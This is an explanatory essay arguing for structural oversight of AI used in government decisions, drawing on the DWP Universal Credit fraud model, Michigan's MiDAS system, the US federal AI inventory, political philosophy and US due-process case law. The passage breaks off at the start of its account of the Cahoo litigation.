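# Ethical and Constitutional Arguments for Structural Oversight of AI in Public Decisions

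## AI in public decisions and the idea of a structural check

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate and whom to detain. Structural oversight means constraining such a system as a whole through standing institutions: a law that authorises it, tests before it is used, independent audits and court review. The main alternative is to leave each person harmed by a decision to challenge it. Supporters of structural oversight draw on moral philosophy, constitutional law, official inquiries into failed systems, and experiments on how people work with machine advice. Opponents mostly hold that competition, contracts and existing law are enough.

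### One request for money, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age with low or no earnings. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before the first payment arrives can request an advance. In the 2024–25 financial year, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine-learning model to check requests for signs of fraud before the money goes out. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record, describes how a request moves through the process.

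The model uses data from the live claim. DWP trained it on the outcomes of past requests, so it identifies features associated with past fraud. It estimates the probability that the new request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a set threshold go to a member of staff, as Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains. That official reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. The official does not see the score or know that a model referred the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against reviewer bias.

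If the official declines the request, the claimant may ask again, and the underlying claim for Universal Credit continues. DWP's privacy policy gives everyone general notice that the department may use AI to process their data, but an official who does not know that the model referred the case cannot mention the referral in the reasons for a refusal. DWP says the claimant can appeal in the ordinary way, with no separate process for the model. The appeal concerns the official's refusal and need not address the score behind it.

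A refusal of this sort is an *AI-assisted decision*, one that an official makes or signs after an AI system has scored or sorted the case or recommended an outcome. An *automated decision* takes effect without meaningful human involvement. DWP states that its model makes no automated decisions, which is true of refusals. However, the same record refers to requests "approved automatically", so the process as a whole does produce automated approvals.

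Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud and set penalties, in many cases with no staff involved, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Northern Express (2025) followed one claimant, Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to get a weekly figure, but her employer reported her actual pay for each week, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. Martin won after a year and a half, and learned the details of the accusation only at the very end. Reports from the time describe MiDAS as an automated computer system, not as AI, but a person accused of fraud by either is in much the same position.

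### What an appeal can find and what an audit can find

*Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. *Due process* is the principle that the state must follow fair procedure, including notice and a chance to be heard, before it takes away liberty or property. American courts use a balancing test, known as the Mathews test, to decide how much procedure is enough. An *individual remedy*, such as an appeal, is a protection that one affected person invokes in one case. A *structural check* is a standing institutional constraint on a whole decision system. In the Universal Credit case, the various checks would reveal different things.

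| Check | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal by the claimant | A wrong refusal in one file | Patterns across files; harm to people who receive no refusal |
| Authorisation by law | Scoring that Parliament never permitted | How well the model performs |
| Testing before use | High or uneven error rates on past data | New kinds of fraud; how staff behave once the model is live |
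| Independent audit | Uneven referral rates among live claims | Whether one claimant's refusal was right |
| Judicial review | Unlawful or unfair procedure | Faults that no litigant can see or prove |

DWP's own statistics give an example of the audit row, although DWP produced them itself. The fairness assessment that it published in July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups of claimants on two rates: the share of a group's requests that the model marks as high risk, and the share of those high-risk requests that officials then refuse as fraudulent. For each rate the analysts compute

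relative likelihood = rate in the group ÷ rate in a comparator group,

where the comparator is the largest group. A value of 1 means parity, and DWP treats values outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. Where both rates are higher for a group, DWP takes the model to be following real differences in fraud risk. Where they diverge, it looks further.

The model referred requests from some age groups more often than those from claimants aged 35 to 44, and was right less often when it did. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials refused referred requests from both groups at about the same rate. The age result is more troubling because the model was less accurate for the groups it referred more often. The nationality result is harder to interpret. If the model refers 6 in 100 requests from one group and 3 in 100 from another, and half of the referrals in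 each turn out to be fraudulent, it is equally accurate for both groups but delays 3 honest claimants in 100 in the first and 1.5 in 100 in the second. DWP judged it reasonable to keep the model running and said it would retrain it to reduce the disparities.

No appeal could have revealed this, because there is no refusal to appeal against when the model refers an honest claimant and the official approves the request. The claimant still gets the money, after waiting a median of one day longer.

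The analysts could test only age, and not race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic, because too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's equality questions. The statistics also count a referral as correct when it ends in an official's refusal, so a mistaken refusal counts as a success for the model.

Outsiders have had to work to learn even this much. In *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* (2022), the charity Public Law Project said that a report by the national auditor gave what it believed was the first confirmation that DWP used machine learning to detect fraud. The charity later obtained an earlier internal fairness analysis through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens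 in Britain, closed its own examination with no further action, as it explained in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). DWP had shown it data, some of it classified, which satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That is compatible with the higher referral rate, since other features of a claim can correlate with nationality, but the public has to rely on the IMA's assessment of the data.

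Michigan's records give some idea of how many errors can go unappealed. In 2017 the state finished reviewing 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator, MIRS News Service reported. The refunds came to $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017). The cases that reached investigators may have differed from the start, so the gap between the two rates does not cleanly measure the effect of human review.

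### The federal inventory and the "high-impact" label

The United States publishes an unusually detailed count of government AI. Most federal agencies must report their AI uses each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The 2025 inventory, which OMB last updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

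A "use" here is a scenario rather than a single decision, so one entry may cover a small trial or a tool that affects a great many claims. Entries also include projects still in development and some that have been retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number in deployment or pilot at 1,818. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most pure research. OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, even if that software stops many people's benefits.

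GovExec counts 56 agencies and a 105 percent rise in reported AI uses from 2024, while the think tank Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), counts 41 agencies and a 69 percent rise. The growth rates differ mostly because GovExec starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' percentages imply a starting point of about 2,130. Some of the rise also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to report research projects, as the trade news site FedScoop found in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

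An OMB memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. Both AI-assisted and automated decisions can qualify, because the definition applies with or without human oversight. An agency must test high-impact AI before deploying it, write an impact assessment, have someone outside the project review that assessment, and monitor the results. It must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and limited pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions.

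The words "principal basis" therefore matter a great deal. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for certain purposes, including fraud detection in government services. DWP sends some requests for advances to an official solely because of its model's score. A federal agency using the same model could still argue that the model isn't high-impact, because the officials never see the score and refuse advances on other grounds. FedScoop reported that agencies decided 110 presumptively high-impact uses were not high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all.

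Agencies also decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported on a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers had said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory. A month earlier, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the federal personnel office had advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. Yet pre-employment screening is on OMB's list.

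Labeling a use high-impact does not guarantee the safeguards either. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk measures. A field may be blank even though someone ran the test, so a reader of the inventory cannot tell whether the test took place.

### Companies, the state and the vendor in between

*Market-led regulation* relies on competition, contracts, insurance, private standards and general law instead of new public oversight. It is mostly a view about how to regulate companies. Due process binds the state, which has a different relationship with people. Someone applying for Universal Credit cannot go to a rival department the way a customer can switch banks.

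The two subjects meet where agencies buy their systems. By Brookings' count, contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed federal uses whose development the inventory describes. If a vendor withholds its code, model and data, OMB requires the agency to test by other means, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. With the latter method, the vendor helps to test its own product. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) that procurement is the point at which public authority passes into the design of a system, and that vendors should have to demonstrate their safeguards before they win a contract. Market tools can be used in procurement, but they are less applicable to DWP's model, which the department runs without any third party.

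### The argument in four claims

The case for structural oversight comes down to a chain:

1. AI systems that score, sort or decide about people on a government's behalf exercise public power.
2. Public power must be answerable.
3. Individual remedies do not make it answerable when a system operates at scale.
4. Structural checks do, at an acceptable cost.

The argument needs all of these, so a critic has to defeat only one.

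A system's power is least obvious when an official makes the final decision. Santoro argues that the system still exercises power in such cases, because a reviewer at the end of the process sees only what earlier choices about objectives and data have let through. On another view, the official holds the power and the model only sorts cases. The DWP case partly supports Santoro, since whoever set the threshold helped decide which honest claimants would wait, and an official handling a single file cannot revisit that choice.

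Few people reject answerability outright, but people justify it in different ways. Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* bases it on human rights, for which governments are the "primary duty-bearers", while the philosopher Seth Lazar derives it from a theory of legitimate power.

Michigan's reversals are strong evidence of the limits of individual remedies, though they come from one old system. A defender of appeals could reply that the state should have written clearer letters and paid for legal help. Those reforms might well have helped many of the people who never appealed, but they would do nothing for someone who is delayed or singled out by a model and never receives a refusal.

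The claim about cost is the most open to challenge. In its favour, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that an agency can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. But he also describes how safeguards accumulate. A recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number, took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. Just Security raises the opposite worry, that an agency's risk assessments become a formality under pressure to cut budgets, and proposes an independent commission to review them. The commission would add to the cost, and it would need enough power to make an agency change or abandon a system it had already paid for.

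## Moral arguments from legitimacy, explanation and arbitrary power

Philosophers who agree that public power must be answerable disagree about whom it must answer to. Some argue that a government owes an answer mainly to the person it refuses, in which case a clear letter and a working appeal might be enough. Others argue that it owes an answer to everyone it governs, which would require it to open whole systems to inspection. Philosophers have also argued that unchecked power is wrong even when its holders explain themselves, and that a shared system can wrong people by shutting them out everywhere at once.

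### Lazar on power and good aims

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power over another person as the ability to shape their prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. DWP has this kind of power over someone who asks for an advance on Universal Credit, because it can delay their money and they have no comparable control over the department.

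AI can increase the degree of power (how much it affects someone), its scope (how many of their choices it reaches) and its concentration (how few people hold it). Lazar's main example of concentration is COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested. Some American courts use it when deciding whom to detain before trial. Its vendor, Northpointe, keeps secret how the score is calculated. In the past, nobody could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once without going through legislatures or courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. One definition might require a given score to mean the same chance of rearrest in every racial group, and another might require the model to wrongly label the same share of each group as dangerous. A judge can ignore the score in one case but cannot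 change it for other defendants.

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a reply to Lazar's later lectures, Jørgensen (2023) doubts that algorithmic power is so different from older kinds. Law also controls people by leaving options out, as when American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974. Jørgensen would start from what governed people are entitled to rather than from who holds power, partly because many small decisions can oppress people without anyone being in charge. The reply broadens Lazar's argument more than it undermines it.

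Lazar thinks that power needs justifying, though it is not always bad, because three values are at stake. Someone with power over you might interfere with you wrongly, which threatens your negative liberty. The two of you also stand in a hierarchy, which threatens relational equality. If one person has power over everyone else in a group, the group is not governing itself, so it lacks collective self-determination.

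A good enough aim can outweigh these objections, but only if less objectionable methods wouldn't work nearly as well, and even then the objections remain. Even if DWP's model caught only fraudsters and never delayed an honest claimant, it would still matter whether anyone had permitted DWP to use it, and whether anyone could stop the department if the model got worse.

Lazar therefore asks what people use power for, how they exercise it (legitimacy) and whether they are entitled to it (authority). To be legitimate, the powerful should have no more power than their purpose requires. They should follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and show the evidence to anyone they decide against. Others must be able to challenge and ultimately replace them. Authority to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which can be hard to trace when a vendor's engineers have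 turned a statute into software.

These standards are separate from statistical fairness. A model could make equally few mistakes about every group and still be used by someone with no right to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that who may hold the power should be settled first, since debating how to make a system fair assumes the power is legitimate. They add that an agency that already has a legitimate power needs to justify it again only if automation brings in a new party, such as a vendor, or changes the power itself. DWP was entitled to check claims for fraud long before it had a model, but it is debatable whether scoring every request is the same power or a new one.

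### The publicity requirement

Lazar thinks that a state does not really meet his standards if its citizens cannot possibly find out whether it does. Citizens cannot hold officials to rules if they can't tell whether the officials follow them. They also do not live as equals with those who govern them if they cannot know how the officials treat them. Authorisation is like consent in that agreeing to something without knowing what it is hardly counts as agreeing.

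To show that authority also depends on publicity, Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. The town did choose this person, but the constable cannot prove it. You seem to have no more reason to obey than if any passer-by had told you to.

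Lazar concludes that power must meet a *publicity requirement*: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. They cannot find this out unless the powerful can explain their decisions. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people they decide about.

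This matters even when a decision is correct. If an agency uses an unauthorised model to stop a fraudulent payment, the fraudster may have no valid complaint, but on Lazar's view everyone else does, because the agency has used their collective power in a way they never permitted.

To meet this duty, an agency only has to be able to give an explanation when someone with standing asks for one, and it can often explain the system instead of each decision. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in the data would flip the result, and which people made the important choices, but they do not need to understand the mathematics. For Universal Credit advances, the explanation would include who set the score above which a request goes to an official, and on what grounds.

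The weakest step is the claim that people who cannot tell whether the state treats them as equals are, for that reason, not its equals. A critic could say instead that secrecy only makes abuse more likely. Publicity would then be one safeguard among others, to be judged by how much abuse it prevents and by its drawbacks. This less ambitious argument still supports making systems public when they affect many people.

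### Vredenburgh and Binns on the person affected

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* starts from the person facing the decision. Its model case is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of. Martin, the Michigan claimant, was in a similar but milder position until the end of her case.

Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right is a limit on what decision makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and contest mistakes. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, such as a benefits agency.

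To contest a decision, people need to know the rule and the reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what tends to bring about the outcome that the rule rewards. Most of this has little to do with the inside of a model. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian system for detecting welfare debts, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year and so credited seasonal workers with earnings in fortnights when they had little or no income. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. If Michigan had told Martin that MiDAS compared her weekly figures with her employer's, she might have cleared up the mismatch much sooner.

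Some people would need help to use even a good explanation. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, an American who was rejected for a series of low-skilled jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to make a discrimination complaint. Since most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family, Vredenburgh concludes that institutions should also provide free experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers. This also answers part of the worry about cost, because an agency can explain its general rules once and leave the experts to apply them to individuals.

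Reuben Binns asks what would make an explanation good enough. A bank might refuse someone a loan and explain how its model works, but the customer might distrust machine learning altogether. If the bank's standards decide whether the explanation is adequate, accountability is a formality, but if the customer's do, anyone can veto a sensible system. Binns proposes using *public reason*, the principle that those who exercise power should justify it on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or wider philosophy. The principle limits complaints as well as decisions, so someone who used to get housing because landlords favoured their religion could not object when a fairer model removed the advantage.

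Binns adds a standard for judging explanations, while Vredenburgh adds an account of what people can do with them. Both focus mainly on explaining decisions to the person affected, although Binns requires reasons that anyone could accept. Lazar objects that justifying a decision does not show how someone made it or whether they had the authority to make it. People may also need an explanation most when a decision has no justification.

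Public reason does not settle every dispute either. It would rule out flagging claimants for their religion, but reasonable people could still disagree about how many honest claimants DWP may delay to catch one fraudster. Stone and Mittelstadt expect public reason to leave many questions about automated systems unanswered. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that people have a right to explanation in most cases. They reject versions of the right based on public reason, versions about specific bureaucratic decisions, and versions that call for a more general explanation.

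### The republican argument

Republicanism in political philosophy holds that you are unfree if someone else can interfere with you at will, even if they never do. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who gives no cruel orders but could start tomorrow. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, calls being subject to such power *domination*. On this view, an agency that could cut off anyone's benefits without having to answer to a court or a regulator would wrong claimants even if it used the power perfectly.

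Lazar's negative liberty is different because it is about risk. If an agency cuts its yearly chance of wrongly stopping your benefit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, you have become freer on Lazar's account, and if the risk fell to almost nothing, you would have almost no complaint about your liberty. For a republican, your freedom depends on why the risk is low. You may be free if a court is ready to overrule the agency, but you are still dominated if the agency merely has a decent director, who could change their mind or retire.

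Lazar rejects the republican ideal partly because nobody could remove every possibility of interference, and trying to would be undesirable. For example, a court with the power to stop an agency can also make a bad ruling. He also thinks the idea of domination combines liberty, equality and self-government, which are easier to understand separately. Yet he says people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, because relational equality matters in its own right. So Lazar and the republicans usually condemn the same arrangements. They are more likely to disagree about a system that rarely makes errors but whose operators answer to nobody. A republican would condemn such a system, while Lazar might sometimes tolerate it.

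Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations can even increase domination. One popular technique, the *counterfactual explanation*, describes what a person would have to change to get a different result. For example, an immigration system might tell an applicant to have more money in the bank. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents how to keep their child, perhaps by moving house or giving up alcohol. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to tell whether the advice made sense. The explanation would give them some power to get what they want, but it would also give the state more power over how they live.

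Pamuk instead wants governments to justify whole systems, in terms the public can understand, against standards set through politics. The objection applies mainly to explanations that only list instructions. Vredenburgh's version includes the reasons for the rule, so parents would at least have a basis for argument. But each family would still have to argue separately about a system that none of them chose.

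### When one score decides everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) first concede that an employer or lender who makes a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary when the selection method serves the decision maker's own goals badly. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns is foolish, but applicants have no right to an employer who pursues profit efficiently. An employer who rejects people for their race does wrong them, but by discriminating rather than by being arbitrary.

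An arbitrary decision method is harder to escape when a whole sector uses it. Machine-learning models often pick up accidental patterns in their data. One image classifier distinguished wolves from dogs by the presence of snow. A pneumonia-detection system relied on the word "PORTABLE", which a mobile scanner stamped on its images, because patients scanned that way were more likely to be ill. A person rejected because of a quirk like this can go to another employer, but that won't help if every employer uses the same model. Buying from different vendors may not help either, because they may have trained their models on the same data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) also cites evidence that outcomes can converge when systems share only some of their components.

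An invented example shows the size of the effect. Five local training schemes each fund everyone who qualifies, and a person needs only one of them. Each scheme has its own assessor, who wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants, and the assessors make their mistakes independently. The chance that all five reject the same qualified person is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that the schemes all switch to one shared score, which also wrongly rejects 10 percent. Anyone who fails at one scheme fails at all of them, so the chance is 1 in 10. If 100,000 qualified people apply to all five schemes, the expected results are:

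| | Five independent assessors | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | About 41,000 | 10,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

The shared score makes no more mistakes than the assessors did, but its mistakes affect fewer people, who are then rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong lies in this exclusion, because shutting someone out of an important part of life requires a strong justification and an arbitrary method has none. Even a method that works well may lack a strong justification if its only merit is that it helps the company using it.

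The example depends heavily on the assessors making independent mistakes, and human assessors often share training and prejudices. Suppose that 1 applicant in 100 has a record that all five assessors misread, and that their other mistakes are independent. If each assessor still wrongly rejects 10 percent of applicants overall, all five wrongly reject about 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants. The shared score is then about 10 times worse than the five assessors, instead of 10,000 times worse.

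Data from real hiring point in the same direction. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers by having applicants play online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, pymetrics's models recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent would have produced a figure of about 0.02 percent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, the firms' rejections overlapped about as much as independent decisions would.

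The study does not show that the rejections were mistakes, and applicants may have kept applying for jobs that did not suit them. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated everyone applying for every position, every applicant was recommended by at least one model. Even so, people would have to submit 25 applications to bring the chance that all are rejected below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

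Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm does not change how many people end up without a job if the number of jobs is fixed. If three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether or not the firms share a ranking. A given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings if the firms share one, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if each firm has its own. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single ranking may make discrimination easier to find.

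However, Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm can exclude more people where everyone above a fixed score gets in, as in the training schemes. Many public benefits also work this way. Everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to Universal Credit, so wrongly refusing one claimant does not free up a place for another. The reply is stronger where numbers are limited, as with social housing or the cases a fraud team can investigate.

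Creel and Hellman wrote mainly about hiring and lending, so their argument does not apply straightforwardly to governments. A national benefits agency could shut someone out completely before it had any AI. The argument adds most where one score replaces many officials who would judge differently, or where several agencies use the same product, as with COMPAS. Creel and Hellman treat criminal justice separately because other rights already make arbitrariness wrong there. The same is plausibly true of benefits. If so, arbitrariness is already wrong in a single case, and a shared score spreads it to many.

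As a remedy, Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random among several models that perform about equally well. If each of the five schemes drew one of two such models, and only one of the two wrongly rejected a particular applicant, all five schemes would reject that person 1 time in 32. But a benefits agency that did this would sometimes decide identical claims differently, which conflicts with Lazar's demand to treat like cases alike. Having someone re-examine rejected claims by a different method would spread the errors without a lottery.

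### Opaque officials, fraud and accuracy

Human officials are often opaque too. The reasons they give afterwards may have little to do with what moved them, and the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts for related reasons that people have a right to a human decision. Lazar replies that an institution can explain a decision without reading the official's mind, by showing what procedure the official followed, what evidence they had and whether they treated similar cases alike. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, and Binns could ask for the same public justification from a person as from a model. A republican would want checks on officials as well. For Creel and Hellman, a thousand inscrutable officials with different quirks might even be better than one inscrutable score. The opacity of officials is a good reason not to demand more of AI than of people, but it does little to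 weaken these arguments.

The case for secrecy is harder to dismiss, since a fraudster who knows what a model looks for can avoid it. Lazar accepts this and says that governments can sometimes explain a system to the public's representatives in private, as they do with military secrets. The IMA's review of DWP's data partly followed this approach, although the IMA is not an elected body. With private explanations, however, ordinary citizens can no longer check the system for themselves.

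Vredenburgh's argument leaves less room for secrecy, because an explanation given only to a committee does not help a claimant contest a refusal. An agency could still publish its general rules, such as which income people must declare, without revealing its fraud signals. Binns's argument also limits secrecy, though an agency could publicly defend a model's purpose and error rates while keeping its inputs private. Republican theorists can accept secrecy if an independent body sees everything and can stop the system. Creel and Hellman's argument requires no public disclosure, since an auditor could count how often the same people are rejected everywhere. Choosing models at random might even make a system harder to game.

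The most serious objection is that accurate outcomes matter more than reasons. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Lazar answers that the medical case is special because doctors can test treatments in trials, patients have grounds to trust doctors, and both want the patient to recover. When a judge detains a defendant, by contrast, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. DWP has a related problem because it treats an official's refusal as proof of fraud in its statistics.

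Judging by outcomes therefore requires someone to test a system properly, which is itself a structural check. It also requires a decision about which errors matter most, and Binns's demand for shared reasons can help with that. Vredenburgh accepts complex models where they predict better, as long as people can still understand and use the general rules. But for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out procedures that leave people unable to work out how to comply.

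A republican objects to unchecked power however well someone uses it, so a system's accuracy does not answer the objection. The argument therefore still holds as systems become more accurate, but it also counts against systems that do a lot of good. If an unaccountable system really did keep hundreds of innocent people out of jail, many would think it worth having until someone could build a better one. Lazar's view allows for this, since good enough ends can outweigh the objections to power when no better means exist.

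Creel and Hellman face a trade-off. If the shared score in the training example wrongly rejected only 2 percent of qualified people, total wrong rejections would fall from 50,000 to 10,000, but 2,000 people would be wrongly rejected everywhere instead of 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose every chance than to lose one.

### Explanations for individuals and checks on systems

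Binns's argument mainly supports explanations for individuals. It would make an agency think through its goals and limits before using a model, but it does not by itself require a standing body to examine them. Vredenburgh's argument also begins with individuals, who can do little with an explanation unless they can appeal, but parts of it apply beyond individual cases. Free advocates who see many clients can notice patterns that no single claimant would, and people cannot have a say in a rule unless the agency explains it before adopting it.

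Lazar's argument directly supports structural checks, because the community needs to know about the system, not just one case file. Public records, independent testing and audits would all help. But publicity alone might leave people well informed about a system they could not change, so it is just as important that someone be able to challenge the powerful, which legitimacy also requires.

The republican argument gives the strongest support for an outside body that can halt a system. DWP's fairness assessment would not satisfy a republican, since DWP was judging its own model. Creel and Hellman's argument supports a different check, following the same people across agencies to see whether one tool keeps shutting them out. Neither argument depends on a general right to an explanation, so both could still hold if Karlan and Kugelberg are right that people have no such right.

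## Due process in United States courts

American law gives people a legal right to an explanation, though it is narrower than a general moral right would be. The Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process. Courts treat a public benefit that someone already receives as property, so an agency that wants to stop it must say why and hear the recipient's side. This right belongs to individuals, and much of the litigation over automated decisions has depended on whether people can use it to challenge a whole system.

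### Goldberg, Mathews and the cost of a safeguard

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), people on welfare in New York City challenged how the city cut off their benefits. They could object in writing beforehand, but they got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that a hearing had to come first, because someone poor enough to need welfare may have nothing to live on in the meantime. The city had to give its reasons in advance and let recipients speak in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide based on the rules and the evidence presented at the hearing.

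Six years later the Court asked for less. George Eldridge was receiving Social Security disability benefits when officials concluded, mostly from medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, and they stopped the payments without a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court found this procedure fair. Disability benefits do not depend on being poor, doctors can put most of the relevant evidence in writing, and Eldridge could still have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The Court weighed three factors:

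1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure produces a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and effort that the safeguard would take.

The Court gave no formula, but the balance is roughly that a safeguard is worth requiring if

reduction in the chance of an error × harm from an error > cost of the safeguard.

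Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that automation undermines both the hearing and the balancing of interests that due process requires. People who never receive meaningful reasons cannot prepare for a hearing, and the hearing officer tends to presume that the computer is right. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Programmers also alter rules when they turn them into code, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally need.

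Citron argues that courts applying the Mathews test undervalue working out how a computer system reaches its decisions, because a court looking at one claimant counts the whole cost and almost none of the benefit. The work is expensive, but an agency pays for it only once, and the benefit grows with every later decision the system gets right.

Suppose a state agency uses a program to review 100,000 benefit cases, and it wrongly terminates benefits in 10 percent of them. A $500,000 test would reveal enough faults to reduce that rate to 6 percent. Each benefit is worth $3,000.

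| | One claimant | All 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected wrongful terminations averted | 0.04 | 4,000 |
| Expected value of benefits protected | $120 | $12 million |
| Cost per error averted | $12.5 million | $125 |

The $500,000 test is well worth its cost across the whole caseload, though not for a single case, where it protects an expected $120. It would cover its cost at about 4,200 cases. This assumes that the agency fixes what the testers find. If the test averted only 100 errors, each would cost $5,000 to avert, which is more than the benefit. The agency also has a financial incentive not to test, because averting 4,000 errors means paying out $12 million that it would otherwise have kept.

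The Mathews test leaves more room for this way of counting than Citron's criticism might suggest. The Court said that the risk of error in the generality of cases should shape procedure, and it looked at how often later reviews had reversed officials' decisions. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent of decisions appealed to a hearing, depending on how it was calculated. The Court gave these statistics little weight, but a judge could still apply the test to a whole system if the lawsuit is about the system.

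### How MiDAS decided who had committed fraud

The litigation over MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, shows how hard it can be to bring such a lawsuit. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of how the system worked. One contractor had recommended automation because the agency's staff thought fraud findings were too punitive and were reluctant to make them.

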